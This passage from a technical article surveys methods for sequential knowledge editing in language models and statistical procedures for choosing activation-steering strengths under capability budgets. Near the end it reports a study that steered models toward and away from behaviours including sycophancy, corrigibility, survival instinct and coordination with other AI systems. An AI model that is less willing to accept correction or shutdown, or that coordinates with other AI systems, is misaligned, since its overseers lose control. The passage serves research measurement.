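| EMMET | 54.6 / 30.6 / 3.7 | 71.5 / 41.3 / 6.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 88.7 / 52.9 / 4.7 | 95.7 / 51.9 / 7.1 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GEDIT | 85.4 / 50.1 / 4.9 | 98.1 / 57.9 / 8.2 | 96.4 / 67.8 / 15.0 |

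GEDIT was clearly best on the two larger models, but AlphaEdit stored slightly more facts on GPT2-XL. The zeros also show the weakness of the looser test, which only compares two probabilities. By that test, the ruined EMMET and AlphaEdit versions of Llama still had an efficacy of about 50%.

After 10,000 edits, HSE had collapsed on Llama too, while GEDIT still gave the new answer to 64.7% of paraphrased prompts. On GPT-J, GEDIT's specificity was 6.1%, higher than AlphaEdit's 3.6% but less than half the original 14.3%, so even the best method had lost most of the neighbouring facts.

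Larger batches helped the other methods a great deal, because editing the same number of facts then takes fewer updates. On a second dataset of questions and answers, AlphaEdit's generalization on Llama rose from zero with single edits to 68.5% with batches of 20 and 78.1% with batches of 200.

Editing damaged general abilities less than it damaged neighbouring facts. GEDIT's MMLU score on Llama fell from 62% to 58% after 10,000 edits, and its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews started at 96.5% and stayed above 92%. The other methods' scores fell to 10% on MMLU and 50% on sentiment. Each test had only 200 questions, so a four-point drop is within sampling error.

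### Which part of GEDIT helps

To separate the two changes, Liu and colleagues added each of them to older methods and repeated the 10,000 edits. This table shows efficacy on GPT-J:

| Method | Original penalty | With low-rank penalty | With adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | 54.6% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| HSE | 26.7% | 71.7% | 78.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 83.7% | 85.4% | 84.1% |

On Llama, the low-rank penalty raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from zero to 77.8%, but it only delayed the collapse of EMMET from 2,000 edits to 4,000 and that of HSE from 7,000 to 10,000. Adaptive λ kept EMMET and HSE working to the end but only delayed AlphaEdit's collapse from 2,000 edits to 5,000. The two changes therefore seem to fix different problems.

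Both comparisons probably overstate what the changes contribute, because the older methods kept their default λ. A different damage matrix makes the same λ stronger or weaker, and some of the defaults suited these models badly. HSE scored zero on Llama at every fixed λ up to 20,000, for example, but had an efficacy of 40.2% at 50,000. A better test of adaptive λ is a sweep of fixed values with GEDIT's own damage matrix, shown here for Llama:

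| Fixed λ | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 66.1% | 41.2% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 72.8% | 60.9% | 5.2% |
| 15,000 | 76.3% | 61.5% | 7.4% |
| 20,000 | 71.1% | 58.1% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 38.6% | 27.4% | 16.7% |

A penalty that is too weak reduces efficacy as well as specificity, as in the sweep by Yoon and colleagues. Liu and colleagues report that adaptive λ beat the best fixed value in every setting, but some margins were small. Generalization on Llama was 64.7% with adaptive λ and 61.5% with the best fixed value, and specificity on GPT-J was 6.1% and 5.5%, respectively. Much of the practical benefit may be that the rule sets a suitable average strength for each model without a sweep.

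The size of the core, set by γ, mattered more than $c$. On GPT-J, efficacy was about 10 points higher at γ = 0.9 than at 0.85 or 0.95. A team adopting GEDIT should therefore tune γ first.

At some stages, GEDIT preserved more neighbouring facts than HSE even though it changed the outputs for ordinary keys more, as measured by the average squared change that the penalty is meant to limit. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GEDIT leaving the core untouched. If they are right, a given change does more harm in the core than elsewhere, and the damage formula used in this section is only a rough guide to how many facts an edit will disturb.

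### Should hard edits get a weaker penalty?

GEDIT relaxes the penalty for the very facts that do the most damage per unit of success. The three-fact example shows what this can cost. Both rules below store two edits' worth of change:

| Rule | $s=9$ | $s=1$ | $s=0.1$ | Effective number of edits | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.29 for all | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| λ = $s/2$ for each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 4.94 |

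Measured by damage, the adaptive rule is worse than a fixed penalty. It does 3.6 times as much, nearly all of it from editing the hardest fact.

But adding up fractions is a poor way to count facts, because a model either gives the new answer or does not. Suppose it does so once an edit achieves 60% of its change. The common λ then changes two facts, and the adaptive rule changes all three. A common λ would have to fall to 0.067 to bring the hardest fact up to 60%, which would push the other two far past 60% and bring the total damage to 4.59. The adaptive rule with $c=1.5$ brings each fact to exactly 60% with a total damage of 4.00, so it is better if every fact on the list has to change.

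Most of that damage can still be avoided by leaving the hardest fact unedited, since it accounts for 3.60 of the 4.00 and the two easier facts together account for 0.40. Whether editing the hardest fact is worth the damage depends on the fact itself, and neither rule can determine that.

With λ fixed at 15,000, Liu and colleagues found that hard edits tended to fail and did little harm, while easy edits succeeded and did more. This agrees with the formula, in which damage at a fixed λ rises with $s$ until $s=\lambda$. The hard edits therefore did little harm because the penalty blocked them. With adaptive λ, efficacy stayed high across the whole range of penalties, but the paper does not show how the harm to neighbouring facts varied over that range.

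A team can estimate the damage of each edit before making it, because computing $\|r\|^2/s$ requires only the key, the residual and the damage matrix. It can sort the edits by this number, apply the adaptive rule to most of them and set a minimum λ, so that the hardest edits fail instead of damaging the model. Important facts whose edits fail can go into the prompt or into a memory outside the weights. In a test with 2,000 edits on Llama, one such memory, GRACE, lowered specificity only from 21.3% to 20.5%. It gave the new answer to 96.2% of the original prompts but only 10.3% of paraphrases, compared with 68.4% of paraphrases for GEDIT, so it suits facts that users ask about in predictable words.

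## Controlling drift over thousands of edits

Weight edits accumulate, but the penalty in the closed-form edit limits each change separately, not their sum. A value of λ that works well for one edit can therefore ruin a model after a few thousand.

### How small changes add up

Suppose each edit changes a matrix by 0.5% of its original norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the changes point in unrelated directions, 10,000 of them add up to $0.5\%\times\sqrt{10{,}000}$, or 50% of the original norm. If they all point the same way, they add up to 50 times the original norm.

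Real edits fall somewhere in between. Treat each change as one long vector of length $\delta$, and let $c$ be the average cosine between two of them. After $n$ edits, the accumulated change has length

$$\delta\,\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)\,c\big)}$$

| Average cosine between edits | Accumulated change after 10,000 edits (original norm = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 |
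| 1 | 50 |

Two edits with a cosine of 0.01 are 89.4° apart and look unrelated, but 10,000 edits with that cosine between each pair drift ten times as far as unrelated edits would.

Damage grows with the square of the change. If every edit does the same damage alone, 10,000 unrelated edits do 10,000 times as much damage as one edit, and 10,000 aligned edits do 100 million times as much. A benchmark that shows no loss after one edit is therefore poor evidence that a long sequence will be safe.

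One way to reduce drift is to remove whatever the edits have in common. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies editors that take a gradient for each edit, subtract the running mean of all gradients so far, divide by their running spread, and compute the update from the result. As the estimate of the mean improves, the shared part of the updates disappears. Over 20,000 edits to GPT-J, the cosine similarity between consecutive updates stayed close to zero. After 500,000 edits with the paper's own editor, StableEdit, Llama-3-8B answered 72% of the edited questions correctly, up from 25% before editing.

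They also report that performance collapses without this normalization, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on the edited questions barely changed without it, at 39.13% compared with 39.14% before any editing. The updates had become too small to have an effect, so this test does not show what unnormalized updates of a useful size would do.

### Norm growth in the edited layers

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices grew with every update, reaching more than ten times their original value with MEMIT and about twice their original value with AlphaEdit. The matrices in all other layers stayed the same.

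If the accumulated change was orthogonal to the original weights, its norm must have been about 9.95 times theirs to produce tenfold growth. A hundred unrelated updates of equal size could add up to that only if each was about as large as the original matrix. More likely, the updates partly aligned or grew as the sequence went on.

Large weights in a few layers are harmful because the residual stream is the sum of the layers' outputs, so layers whose outputs have larger norms influence it more. In the unedited model, the MLP in layer 8 contributed about 1% of the sum of these norms. After 10,000 edits, it contributed 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five layers that MEMIT edits together contributed 85%. Gupta and colleagues argue that this growth helps the edits succeed, because the edited layers can override the others, but also outweighs information needed for unrelated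 tasks.

A companion study, *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Gupta, Fang and colleagues, 2025), found the same growth with four editors over 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On GPT2-XL, performance declined on eight tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase detection, grammar, commonsense inference, dialogue and MMLU. After 2,000 edits with ROME, activations near the end of the model were about half as long as before. Activations had also shifted position, so simple classifiers that could distinguish the original model's layers almost perfectly began to assign them to the wrong layer, starting just after the edited one.

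Norm growth is not harmful in itself. Gupta, Fang and colleagues also observed it across checkpoints of Llama-2-7B from ordinary further training, which does not ruin models. They suggest that ordinary training is safe because all the matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges only a few. Since norm and damage both rise with the number of edits, showing that norm growth causes the damage requires an experiment that limits the norm.

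### Early stopping and a norm constraint

Gupta and colleagues tried two remedies. One stops the search for the target value around the point where the new answer becomes the most probable one in every test context. Normally the search continues long after the model has learned the new answer. Llama-3-8B gave facts from its original training an average probability of 0.49, but gave facts inserted by MEMIT 0.77. Stopping the search earlier lowered the average for inserted facts to 0.41 and cut the time per edit by 61%.

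The other remedy adds the size of the weight change to the objective:

$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta K_1-R\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\|\Delta k_0\|^2+\lambda_n\|\Delta\|^2$$

This is equivalent to adding $\lambda_n/\lambda$ to every eigenvalue of the damage matrix $C$. MEMIT's own penalty is almost zero for changes in directions that ordinary keys rarely use, so the weights can grow a great deal in those directions. The new term sets a minimum penalty for every direction. With the published settings for Llama-3-8B, $\lambda_n=20$ and $\lambda=15{,}000$, that minimum is 0.0013 on the scale of $C$.

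The two remedies together are called ENCORE. The table shows results on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits. The first three scores come from the looser test, on which guessing would give about 50%. Fluency measures variety in the generated text, and low values indicate repetition.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 373 |
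| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 561 |
| With norm constraint | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 367 |
| ENCORE | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% | 524 |

The norm constraint helped most in keeping the edits effective, but only early stopping restored fluency. ENCORE roughly maintained the original model's performance throughout editing on six general tasks with 100 questions each. This required both methods on Llama-3-8B but only the norm constraint on Llama-2-7B.

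The constraint did not help every editor. With EMMET on Llama-2-7B, the best nonzero $\lambda_n$ lowered the combined editing score from 76.3 to 74.1 and made general performance worse. The norm still doubled with AlphaEdit, even though AlphaEdit already has a similar term.

### A feedback loop through the target values

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why limiting each change may not be enough. Consider an exact edit of one fact with plain Euclidean length as the measure of damage. The edit changes only how the matrix acts on the key $k$, replacing the old output $v_{\text{old}}$ with the target value $v_{\text{new}}$. The squared norm of the matrix therefore changes by

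$$\|W_n\|^2-\|W_{n-1}\|^2=\frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The matrix's norm grows whenever the target value is longer than the output it replaces. This usually happens, because the search starts from the old output and adds a correction. For example, with a key of length 1, an old output of length 5 and a perpendicular correction of length 3, the matrix's squared norm rises by 9.

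A larger matrix then produces longer outputs, and the next search starts from those. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the squared lengths of both vectors rose in proportion to the squared norm of the matrix, but the target values rose faster. Each edit therefore multiplies the squared norm by a factor slightly above 1. If that factor were 1.001, the norm would be 12 times its original value after 5,000 edits. Capping the correction does not stop this feedback, because the correction still starts from an output that keeps getting longer.

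Their fix, *norm anchoring*, rescales every target value to a fixed length $\tau$ while keeping its direction. The user measures $\tau$ once, as the typical length of target values in trial edits to the original model. If the matrix has grown enough to make an old output longer than $\tau$, the next edit shrinks the matrix, which keeps its norm bounded.

Editing lifespan here is the number of single edits before the combined score (the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity) first falls to 60 or below. The editor RECT applies only part of each weight change.

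| Editor | Llama-3-8B: without → with anchoring | GPT-J: without → with anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 → 1,400 | 2,800 → 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 → over 20,877 | 17,000 → over 20,877 |

The paper's headline figure, a lifespan more than four times as long, matches the results on Llama-3-8B. On GPT-J, the editors that still collapsed lasted at most twice as long. MEMIT still collapsed, which suggests that norm growth is not the only cause of failure.

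Anchoring did not weaken individual edits. In 1,000 separate edits with AlphaEdit, efficacy was 99% with anchoring and 98% without. After the full sequence of 20,877 edits to Llama-3-8B, anchoring raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 66% to 98% and its specificity from 50% to 60%. But the unedited model's specificity was 90% and guessing would give 50%, so the anchored model had lost about three quarters of its margin over guessing even though anchoring preserved the matrix norms.

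The authors caution that a fixed $\tau$ may be a poor choice if the difficulty or kind of edit, or the need to protect neighbouring facts, changes substantially. They found moderate sensitivity in their own tests. Varying $\tau$ from 4.6 to 6.0 changed the combined score after 4,000 edits by less than one point. But with MEMIT, making the hardest edits first lowered the score after 1,000 edits from 80 to 69, even with anchoring.

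### Three places for the penalty

A penalty can apply to each step, to the accumulated change from the pretrained weights, or to the target values. ENCORE's norm constraint applies to each step, although its formula refers to the "original" weights. In a sequence of edits, these must be the weights just before each update. The formula contains only the current batch of facts, so starting from the pretrained weights every time would erase all earlier updates.

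A simplified case shows how the first two options differ. Suppose every edit needs a push of 1 in the same direction, and $D$ is the drift so far. A penalty on each step minimises $(x-1)^2+\lambda x^2$, while a penalty on the accumulated change minimises $(x-1)^2+\lambda(D+x)^2$. The solutions are

$$x=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\qquad\text{and}\qquad x=\frac{1-\lambda D}{1+\lambda}$$

At λ = 0.1, the first edit gets a push of 0.91 under both penalties. With the penalty on each step, drift reaches 91 after 100 edits and keeps growing at the same rate. The penalty on total drift stops it at 10, but by then the push has shrunk to zero, so new edits produce no movement in that direction. Limiting total drift therefore means some later edits will fail.

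Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, penalise the accumulated change and fit all edits so far together. Their method, RLSEdit, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i-V_i\|^2+\lambda_1\|W-W_0\|^2+\lambda_2\|(W-W_0)K_0\|^2$$

where $K_i$ and $V_i$ are the keys and target values of batch $i$. (The paper writes the two penalties as $\lambda^2$ and $\mu^2$.) The sum over edits grows with $t$ but the penalties do not, so fixed penalties weaken relative to the edits. In a direction where each batch contributes 1 to the squared keys, the shrinkage factor from $\lambda_1$ alone is $t/(t+\lambda_1)$. With $\lambda_1=1{,}000$, this is 0.09 after 100 batches and 0.91 after 10,000. To keep the balance constant, the user has to raise the penalties in proportion to the number of edits.

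*LyapLock*, which Wang, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, adjusts the penalty automatically. The user sets a budget for the average preservation loss, which is the squared change in outputs for ordinary keys since the start of the sequence. With the published settings, the rule for the penalty λ simplifies to

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\left(1,\;\lambda_t+\frac{\text{loss}_t}{\text{budget}}-1\right)$$

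When the loss is 20% over budget, λ rises by 0.2, and when the loss is 20% under budget, λ drops by 0.2, though λ never falls below 1. In tests with 10,000 edits, the loss stayed within budget, whereas with the other methods it kept growing. The budget applies to the average loss, so a brief spike can still exceed it.

| What the penalty limits | Effect over a long sequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
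| Each step | Slows drift but sets no ceiling | MEMIT, ENCORE |
| Accumulated change | Can hold drift to a budget, at the cost of weaker later edits | RLSEdit, LyapLock |
| Length of target values | Stops runaway norms but not changes of direction | Norm anchoring |

Norm anchoring can be combined with either ENCORE or LyapLock. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested both combinations on 32,541 single edits from a stream of real changes in Wikidata. ENCORE alone collapsed at around 25,000 edits and finished with an average score of 4%, compared with 64% with anchoring. LyapLock finished at 49% alone and 61% with anchoring. These results fit the idea that limiting each step only delays the problem.

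Comparisons between papers are unreliable here because results depend heavily on settings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report 95% efficacy for LyapLock after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, but the norm-anchoring paper reports 37% for the same method. Specificity was about 70% in both. The lower figure may come from settings that made the preservation penalty too strong for that model. A team could only find this out by running its own sweep.

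### Protecting earlier edits

The original damage matrix represents ordinary text, so it gives no special protection to facts that the team has added. Most recent editing methods therefore include past edits in the objective. GEDIT adds the keys of past edits to the damage matrix, which penalises any further change in the outputs for those keys. LyapLock and RLSEdit instead penalise the distance between those outputs and their target values. Unlike GEDIT's penalty, this can repair a fact that has drifted, because the next update pulls its output back towards the target.

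There is no need to store every old key, because the solution depends on past edits only through the sums of $K_iK_i^\top$ and $V_iK_i^\top$, whose dimensions stay the same however many edits they include. RLSEdit updates the required inverse directly, so the computation per update does not grow with the number of past edits.

After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, RLSEdit's efficacy was 90% over the whole test set but only 71% on the first 500 edits, so early edits are still not fully protected. One likely reason is that later edits change the activations that reach a layer, so a key recorded early may no longer match the key the same subject produces now. Periodically recomputing the keys of important facts would address this.

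When a fact changes more than once, the objective can contain two targets for the same key. If they have equal weight, the best fit is their average, which may express neither answer. A team replacing an earlier edit should therefore subtract that edit's contribution from the sums before adding the new one.

### What to monitor and when to stop

Every edited version should be compared with the original model. Comparing each version only with the one before it hides drift, because small changes can add up over many edits. A penalty on each step has the same weakness.

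| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Norm of each edited matrix, relative to the original | A straight upward line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates exponential growth |
| Norm of the accumulated change, relative to the original matrix | Growth faster than the square root of the number of updates |
| Cosine between the new update and the accumulated change | A value that stays above zero |
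| Length of target values before any rescaling | A steady rise above the length in trial edits |
| Preservation loss on ordinary keys | A loss above the budget |
| Accuracy on past edits, grouped by age | Lower accuracy on the oldest group |
| Neighbouring facts and protected benchmarks | Any score below its limit |

The size of the accumulated change is a more sensitive measure of drift than the norm of the edited matrix. A change half as large as the original weights and at right angles to them raises the norm by only 12%. Comparing each update with the accumulated change also reveals alignment that comparing consecutive updates would miss. If edits have an average cosine of 0.01 with one another, the 10,000th has a cosine of about 0.1 with the sum of the others.

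These quantities take little computation, so a team can record most of them after every update. Benchmarks take longer, but they need to be run often because collapse can be sudden. In tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, MEMIT's combined score on Llama-3-8B was 86 after 300 single edits and 51 after 1,000. When they made the hardest edits first, the score had already fallen to 52 by edit 300. A team that does its trial run on easy facts would therefore overestimate how many edits it can safely make.

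A combined score of 60 is useful for comparing editors but too low as a stopping rule. A model with 98% efficacy, 83% generalization and 50% specificity has a combined score of 71, even though it does no better than guessing on neighbouring facts. The team should set a separate limit for each measure before the sequence begins and stop editing as soon as any limit is breached.

After a breach, the team can return to the last saved version that met every limit, but continuing from there with the same settings will probably lead to the same failure. It may be better to restart from the original weights and use a few large batches to insert all the facts that are still current. This discards the accumulated drift and any edits that later ones replaced, and it takes far fewer updates. The rebuilt model needs the full set of tests, since a large batch can also do damage.

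## Selecting a strength and confirming it on fresh data

A sweep over strengths produces a table of efficacy and side effects, and the team still has to pick one row. Picking by eye favours settings whose test results happened to come out well. A fixed order of steps guards against this:

1. Fix the layer, using only questions about the target behaviour.
2. At that layer, measure efficacy and the protected benchmarks at each strength.
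3. Discard every strength whose loss could exceed the capability budget ε.
4. Take the most effective strength left, or α = 0 if none is left.
5. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them once on questions that played no part in the earlier steps.

Here is an invented sweep with 1,500 benchmark questions and a budget of 3 points. The lower bound is the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the change in score.

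| α | Gain in target behaviour | Answers that changed | Change in benchmark score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4% | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 9 | 8% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 11% | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 19 | 16% | −2.1 | −4.1 |

At α = 2, the measured loss of 2.1 points is within the budget, but the data can't rule out a loss of 4.1 points. The rule therefore gives α = 1.5.

The team must choose the budget before seeing any results. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying such a margin to something substantive, such as a service agreement, rather than a round number. If the frozen setting fails the last step, the team needs new questions before trying another setting, because a test set used to choose the next setting is no longer fresh.

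### Relative dose

The sweep needs a sensible range, and raw values of α from other work are a poor guide to it. The *relative dose* is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

$$\eta=\frac{\|\alpha v\|}{r_\ell},\qquad r_\ell=\text{average length of unsteered activations at layer }\ell$$

*Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) measured these lengths at the middle layer of four models. The last column shows the relative dose of a vector of length 2.

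| Model | Average activation length | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | 0.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | 0.5% |

A steering vector of the same length changes Llama's activations strongly and Gemma's negligibly. Activation length also changes with depth, so the same problem arises between layers of one model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by multiplying the strength by the length of each token's activation.

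The same relative dose, meaning the steering vector's length divided by the average activation length, can have different effects in different models. In some models, a few activation coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and can dominate the average length. A steering vector can then be small relative to the whole activation but large relative to the other coordinates. Relative dose is useful for choosing the range of strengths to sweep, but the sweep still has to be run on each model.

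### Four models and seven behaviours

In November 2026, Raj tested the five-step procedure on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj used difference-of-means vectors to steer each behaviour up and down in each model, which gave 56 combinations.

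To choose the layer, Raj tried every layer at α = 1 and α = −1, then tested strengths up to 2 in both directions on the nine layers around the best one. The chosen layers were 11 to 16 of 32 in three models and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also found that the best layer varies with the concept, and warns that tests at one fixed layer can mislead. Raj did not use the capability tests to choose the layer, so the procedure would miss a layer with a slightly smaller effect but much less damage.

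The protected benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), with about 1,500 questions each. The lower bound had to stay within the budget on all three. Raj then froze each setting and repeated the tests on new questions. A setting *survived* if it still had a clear effect on the behaviour and again met the budget on every benchmark.

| Budget | Combinations with a usable strength | Survived | Survival rate |
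|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The behavioural gains were nearly the same on new data. Across 109 distinct settings, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 12.5 points on the selection data and 12.4 on new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, so nearly all the failures came from the capability check.

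### Why harmless settings fail a one-point budget

Those failures may sound like evidence of damage, but most could occur without any. If a share $p$ of answers changes between right and wrong, and the changes cancel on average, the standard error of the difference in accuracy over $n$ questions is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1{,}500}}\approx 0.8\text{ points}$$

when 10% of answers change. The 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors, or 1.6 points, below the measured change. To keep its lower bound above −1, a model that has lost nothing must appear to *improve* by 0.6 points.

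| Budget | Measured change needed | Chance that a harmless setting passes one benchmark | Chance that it passes three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +0.6 or better | 23% | 1% |
| 3 points | −1.4 or better | 96% | 88% |
| 5 points | −3.4 or better | over 99% | over 99% |

(The last column assumes independent errors.) More settings than this passed in practice, probably because gentle settings change fewer answers. If only 2% of answers change, a harmless setting passes all three benchmarks at the 1-point budget 48% of the time.

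Settings that pass a demanding filter were often lucky. In the 10% case, a harmless setting that passes one benchmark shows an average improvement of 1.1 points. On new questions, that improvement disappears and the setting again has a 23% chance of passing. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a model worse by one standard error. If a team accepts the change only when its measured effect is positive, the accepted measurements are too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

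Raj acknowledges that wide confidence intervals may explain the low survival at 1 point. The jump from 37.5% to 72.7% may therefore reflect the size of the test as much as the models.

### How many questions a budget needs

Rearranging the same calculation gives the number of questions at which a harmless setting passes one benchmark 80% of the time:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p}{\varepsilon^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

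| Answers that change | ε = 1 point | ε = 3 points | ε = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 440 | 160 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 870 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 1,700 | 630 |

These numbers are minimums. If the setting really loses 1 point and the budget is 3, only 2 points remain, and the test needs 2.25 times as many questions as it would if the setting lost nothing. An 80% chance of passing three benchmarks together requires about 50% more questions on each.

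Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses nearly the same formula to check whether compressed models match their originals, but with 1.645 in place of 1.96, which lowers the required number of questions by a fifth. In the public records Singh collected, compression typically changed 14% of MMLU answers, so a margin of 1 point needs 8,656 questions, 2 points needs 2,164, and 3 points needs 962. Singh intends these sample sizes to give an 80% probability of ruling out changes in both directions, but they give only about 60%. They do give 80% for a budget, which limits only losses.

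A harder benchmark does not necessarily require a large sample. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but compression typically changed only 4.8% of its answers, so 749 questions are enough for a 2-point margin. Steering may change a different share of answers. A team can estimate that share from a pilot run of a few hundred questions at the intended strength.

All these numbers apply only when both models answer the same questions. With separate questions and an accuracy of 80%, the test would need about three times as many questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance. It also shows that questions about the same passage do not count as independent. Accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test.

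With too few questions, a team may see no significant drop and wrongly conclude that there was none. With 200 questions and 10% of answers changing, an ordinary significance test would miss a true loss of 4 percentage points more than half the time.

### The best of many settings

If a team tries 20 equally good settings and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be 3.7 points too high on average. With 5 settings the excess is 2.3 points, and with 100 it is 5.0. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes the same effect, known as the winner's curse, in rankings of language models. The excess is smaller when the real differences between settings are large compared with the noise.

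Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this bias in prompt tuning on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Reporting the best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of this gap is not bias, because the reference value weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally and the best prompt may really be better than the average one. In a cleaner comparison, choosing the prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half lowered the reported scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

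In Raj's study, the behavioural gains barely shrank on new data. Each direction had only four nonzero strengths to choose from, and the effects were large compared with the noise.

A capability budget introduces a second bias because the search selects the strongest setting that passes. If the team judged settings by measured loss alone, it would often choose one whose true loss exceeded the budget but whose measured loss happened to fall within it. Using the lower bound reduces this risk, and the final test on fresh questions catches most of the remaining cases.

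Extra tuning options can also change which method scores best. Xenos and colleagues remove unwanted directions from a steering vector by projecting it onto a subspace, which they tune separately for each concept. On personality traits with Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 83.1 with full tuning and 80.1 with fixed settings, while the best competing method scored 82.9. On the AxBench concepts, their method was well ahead even with fixed settings.

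### Why cross-validation does not replace a budget

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose λ in ridge regression. It splits the data into, say, five parts, fits the formula on four, measures the prediction error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Because of the trade-off between bias and variance, this error is lowest at some intermediate λ. The error changes little near its minimum, so a slightly wrong λ hardly matters.

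Efficacy and damage both normally rise with α over the usable range, so neither has such a minimum. Cross-validating efficacy alone selects the strongest setting at which the model still works, while using damage alone selects α = 0 or close to it. The budget therefore has to determine the strength, and the chosen value lies near the limit, where a small error can mean exceeding it.

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose α on separate calibration data by target effect alone and check capabilities afterwards. A method can therefore fail the capability check at the chosen α even though a lower α would have passed. When several strengths score almost equally well, they prefer one whose neighbours also score well to an isolated peak, which is a rule worth copying.

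Xenos and colleagues report the largest effect at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85 out of 100. A fixed threshold works well for comparing methods, but it allows a model that started at 99 to lose 13 points. A limit on the drop from the original model's score avoids this problem.

A team can still use cross-validation to check whether repeating the whole selection on each set of four parts gives similar strengths. If the strengths vary widely, the selection data are too noisy to support any of them.

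### Matched controls

A confirmed gain may not come from the vector's direction, because adding any large vector might make a model agree less simply by disrupting its processing. Raj therefore compared the real vector in each of the 109 settings with 20 substitute vectors of each of three kinds. The last column shows how often the real vector had a larger effect than the 97.5th percentile of its substitutes.

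| Substitute vector | Average gain (real vector: 12.4 points) | Real vector clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.1 | 105 of 109 |
| Same examples, labels shuffled | 0.1 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same KL divergence on unrelated prompts | 0.3 | 92 of 109 |

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, but it may disturb the model much less. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) recommends matching the two vectors' KL divergence on unrelated prompts, so that they disturb the output equally and differ only in how much they move the target behaviour.

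The shuffled control is harder to interpret. Shuffling randomly swaps the labels within pairs, and each swap flips the sign of that pair's activation difference. If all the differences pointed the same way, the shuffled vector, once rescaled to full length, would be either the real vector or its exact opposite. The average gain across shuffles would still be near zero, because the gains from the two cases would cancel.

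Luo and colleagues found partial copies of this kind on Qwen3-14B, where a quarter of 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The four shuffled vectors that had a larger effect than the real vector all had cosines of at least 0.80. Using more example pairs does not remove this overlap. When a real vector fails to beat its shuffled versions, the ones that matched or exceeded it may be near-copies of it, so a team should report the cosines alongside the result.

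### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

Raj also tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on two tasks that the budget did not cover. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and rose more at higher relative doses (rank correlation 0.82). Accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average.

Most individual GSM8K results are inconclusive. The test had only 64 questions, so if a third of the answers change, the standard error is 7 points. Only 14 of the 56 conditions had a confidence interval entirely below zero. The average across conditions is more convincing, but all conditions used the same questions, so an unrepresentative sample would have affected every one.

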